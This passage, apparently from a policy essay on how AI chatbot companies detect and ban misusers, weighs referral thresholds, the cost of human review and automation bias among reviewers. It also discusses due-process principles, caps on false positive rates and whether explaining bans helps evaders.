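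**Referrals.** A referral may be justified at a much lower probability because the harm it prevents can be so large. In the earlier invented example, a looser rule for telling the police added 900 reports, four of which (about 0.4%) concerned future attackers. If preventing an attack justifies 500 mistaken reports, the threshold is 0.2% and the looser rule is worthwhile. If mistaken reports often lead to weeks in custody, so that preventing an attack justifies only 50, the threshold is 2% and the rule isn't worthwhile. The company should tell the police how unsure it is and give them both sides of the conversation, which makes a harsh response to a mistake less likely.

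The arguments conflict most on this row. Someone who thinks the state should never search a person's home on a 1% suspicion will reject the formula's answer, although police can also respond to a weak report by knocking on the door. The table leaves out reports of child sexual abuse material, which American law already requires.

### What review would cost

On the earlier figures, reviewing the example service's flagged users takes about 1,800 hours and leaves 855 misusers and 500 innocent users under suspicion. Suppose the company sends those 1,355 people the rule and the messages at issue, and a second reviewer spends half an hour on each reply. This adds about 680 hours. If the second review clears 80% of the innocent users and mistakenly clears 5% of the misusers, the company bans 812 misusers and 100 innocent users.

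The replies raise precision from 63% to 89%. The company could meet the 50% floor by reading conversations, but it would need the users' answers to get close to 90%. If only half of the innocent users replied, about 300 would still lose their accounts, and precision would be about 73%.

At $60 an hour, both stages cost about $150,000, or 1.5 cents for each of the service's 10 million users. Thorough procedures are cheap because only a tiny share of users are flagged.

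A company that closes millions of accounts can't have a person review each one. It could instead group accounts it suspects for the same reason, such as those opened by one script, and have people review a random sample of each group. If reviewers found no mistakes in a sample of 300, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the group were innocent. Any innocent people in the group would still need a way to appeal, because the sample probably didn't include them.

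### Do reviewers just follow the flag?

These figures assume that reviewers are right 95% of the time, which may be too optimistic when a program's output has already shaped their expectations. People tend to trust automated output too much and discount evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the bias persists with newer AI tools, and that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

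How reviewers respond to false flags matters most for the example service, because 92% of its flags are false. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians making treatment decisions. Their false positive rate was 40% without AI and 55% when they saw inaccurate AI predictions. If reviewers confirmed 55% of the example service's false flags, the company would ban about 5,500 innocent users along with its 855 misusers. Precision would be 13%, compared with 8% without review. Recognising a resume is presumably easier than choosing a treatment, so reviewers should make fewer mistakes on many flags, but judging whether a violent message is a story or a plan may be about as hard.

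Expertise gives reviewers only limited protection against an AI's mistakes. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online crowd workers made decisions about tutoring, and some saw an AI's label. When the label was wrong, the tutors who saw it chose wrongly 66% of the time and the crowd workers 76%. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions. Wrong suggestions also misled people when they came as written reasons or highlighted passages. A screen that highlights the flagged message could therefore bias a reviewer even if it hides the classifier's score.

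Other experiments are more encouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people AI help on 122 questions about which the AI was unsure. Compared with working alone, the more effective kind of help raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right. The help made no significant difference where the AI was wrong, though the paper interprets the gap between the two results as overreliance.

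*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking cases in which a court may rule against a defendant who never responded, rather like a banned user who doesn't appeal. Assisted reviewers caught most but not all of the AI's mistakes, and its correct advice helped them more than its errors hurt them. But that AI was more accurate than unassisted people on every requirement they checked, and a classifier whose flags are usually wrong would help reviewers much less.

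The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) may explain some of the disagreement. Nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four didn't. The evidence was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work, and five of the nine studies that found the bias used online workers with no stake in the answer. A company's reviewers may be less prone to the bias because they are doing their own job, but commercial content moderators often handle hundreds of items a day and decide in seconds, so they may behave more like hurried crowd workers than careful experts.

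A company can have reviewers judge a conversation before they learn the classifier's verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of helping people check facts. Showing them the evidence the AI had found, without its verdict, was the only method that helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Reviewers of flags could likewise read the relevant part of the conversation, mixed in with unflagged conversations, and write down their own judgment before seeing the score.

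Hiding the flag may also make reviewers miss real threats. When the clinicians' software withheld its inaccurate predictions, they recovered some of their accuracy but missed more patients who needed treatment. Clinicians who had used AI before did not show this increase. For a suspected threat to somebody's life, the company should probably show a reviewer everything at once, including the flag, and accept some bias. For a ban, where a pause already protects other people, hiding the flag at first seems better.

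**Arguing for several explanations.** The software could also give the case for and against each possible explanation. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, asked 450 people to report illegal posts and choose the German law each post broke. One AI assistant suggested a single law with a reason, and another gave arguments for and against several laws. When the AI made mistakes, people with the second assistant chose the right law more often. People decided faster with the single suggestion when it was correct, but it didn't improve their written reasons and sometimes made them worse. In the network manager's case, a reviewer might see the arguments that the activity was an attack, a security test or routine maintenance. The study's participants were members of the public, so trained moderators may respond differently.

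To test whether its reviewers merely follow flags, a company can plant 50 conversations it knows to be harmless in the queue, marked as flagged. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time would confirm two or three of them, while one who simply approves flags would confirm nearly all. At ten minutes per conversation, the test takes a little over eight hours per reviewer. It works only if the planted conversations are realistic, so they should include security work and violent fiction.

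Outsiders can use timing as a rough sign of whether a person was involved in a decision. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) used the time between a post and its moderation label to infer how the social network Bluesky had applied the label. Labels that arrive in large numbers within seconds are probably automatic, while those that take hours or days suggest that people were involved. Researchers could study chatbot users' appeals the same way if users told them when they appealed and when they got a reply. A slow rejection would prove little, though, because an unread appeal can also wait in a queue.

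### Fix each case or fix the system?

Most of the safeguards in the table protect one user at a time, as do most of those in *The Santa Clara Principles*, which human rights groups and academics drew up in 2018 and expanded in 2021. The Principles call for notices that identify the content, the rule and how the company detected the content, and for appeals to people who took no part in the original decision. They also call for companies to use automation to remove content or suspend accounts only with "sufficiently high confidence" in its accuracy, even if people also review the decisions.

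Twelve major companies, including Apple, Google and Meta, had endorsed the first version by the time the second was released. The principles' main weakness is that they don't give a number for "sufficiently high". Any company can claim to meet that standard unless it has to publish its error rates, which the principles also ask for.

Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, focus more on the software. They argue that regulators should be able to test systems that score people, and that people should be able to challenge scores that put them in the wrong category. Danielle Citron developed her own approach, technological due process, for government benefits software. The software would record the facts and rules behind each decision. Officials would learn that programs make mistakes, and they would have to explain in detail how much they relied on one.

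Citron also sees a problem with applying the *Mathews* test to software. Courts weigh the cost of a safeguard as if it would recur in every case, as the cost of a hearing does. But once engineers correct a program, every later user benefits at almost no extra cost. If the recruiter's appeal led OpenAI to correct how its classifier handles resumes, the change would help every recruiter who used ChatGPT afterwards. A company that only restores accounts one by one misses most of what it could learn from appeals.

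The legal scholar Evelyn Douek thinks the emphasis on individual cases is a mistake. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) describes how, after Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks in March 2020, its software blocked volunteers who were sewing masks while scammers' advertisements kept running. She argues that both kinds of mistake are unavoidable at that scale, so the useful questions are which error rates are reasonable and which errors to prefer. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) goes further and calls the usual reliance on individual appeals "accountability theatre". She wants regulators to examine the decisions companies make before any case arises, such as how they design their rules and tools.

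This is a strong argument about thresholds, because a company can't learn from appeals that its classifier misses most hate speech in one language, and it can hear every appeal without changing the threshold. It is a weaker argument against hearing banned users. Douek is writing about billions of posts, while people who lose an account are far fewer and have more at stake. Better accuracy on average also doesn't answer a wrongly banned user's complaint that nobody heard her.

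Kate Klonick, another legal scholar, argues in a reply to Douek that it isn't enough to call some things "systemic" and others not (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, 2023). The two approaches can also work together, since appeals provide some of the evidence about where a system fails and audits can find mistakes that nobody appeals.

### Capping the false positive rate

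Regulators could set a limit on mistakes and let companies decide how to meet it. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose this for programs that detect AI-written text. The buyer chooses a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate it will accept, and adjusts each detector's threshold to meet it. The buyer can then compare how much AI writing each detector misses.

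One study tested four detectors on 1,992 passages written by people and on AI-written versions of the same passages. With false positives capped at 0.5%, Pangram missed less than 0.4% of the text from each of four AI models, while OriginalityAI missed 23% of the text from Claude Opus 4. GPTZero could meet the cap only by missing all the AI-written text. Comparing detectors at the same cap shows differences that a single accuracy score can hide.

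A cap for chatbot accounts would need to be far stricter than one for essays. On the example service, a false positive rate of 0.5% would mean flagging about 50,000 innocent users to find at most 1,000 misusers. Even a cap of 0.01%, the strictest that Jabarian and Imas tried, would allow about 1,000 false flags. Their test was too small to check a cap that strict, because a single false flag among its 1,992 passages gives a rate of 0.05%, five times the cap. Three of the detectors each wrongly flagged one passage.

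For bans, a better rule would limit the share of banned users who are innocent. A regulator could have independent reviewers check a random sample of bans and require that no more than 10% be found mistaken. The company could meet this limit with a better classifier, more review or fewer bans. The limit should also apply separately to groups that are often banned by mistake, such as security workers.

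If a regulator limited only wrongful bans, a company could comply by banning almost nobody, so the regulator would also have to track missed misuse. A classifier's accuracy also changes as models and misusers change. For this reason, Jabarian and Imas recommend routine public audits, similar to the stress tests regulators run on banks.

### Do reasons help people evade detection?

Several of these proposals require companies to give reasons, and companies worry that this teaches misusers what to avoid. By a rough estimate for the example service, sending reasons and reading the replies spares 400 innocent users, but it takes about 680 hours of staff time and reviewers mistakenly clear 43 misusers. Using the same weights as before, explanations are worth giving as long as they lower the detection rate by less than about three percentage points. If they lowered it from 90% to 80%, the extra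 misuse would outweigh the benefit to innocent users.

The objection is serious, but it applies much less to the user's own messages than to detection methods, such as the signals that linked two accounts. The company could keep those signals from the user and show them to an independent reviewer, much as European courts can examine a trade secret without passing it on.

*The Santa Clara Principles* allow companies to withhold notice in cases such as spam, phishing and malware, if their published rules say so. Notice does the least good in these cases, because the account is often automated or disposable. The exception should be narrow, since a company could otherwise label a wide range of security work as malware and avoid having to explain its decisions.

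A company could test whether explaining bans helps people evade detection. It could give full reasons to a random half of the people it bans for a less dangerous violation, such as fake reviews, and only the name of the rule to the others. If the first group came back and evaded detection no more often than the second, the company would have little reason to withhold explanations for that violation. The result might not apply to well-resourced attackers, who have more to gain from studying each explanation.
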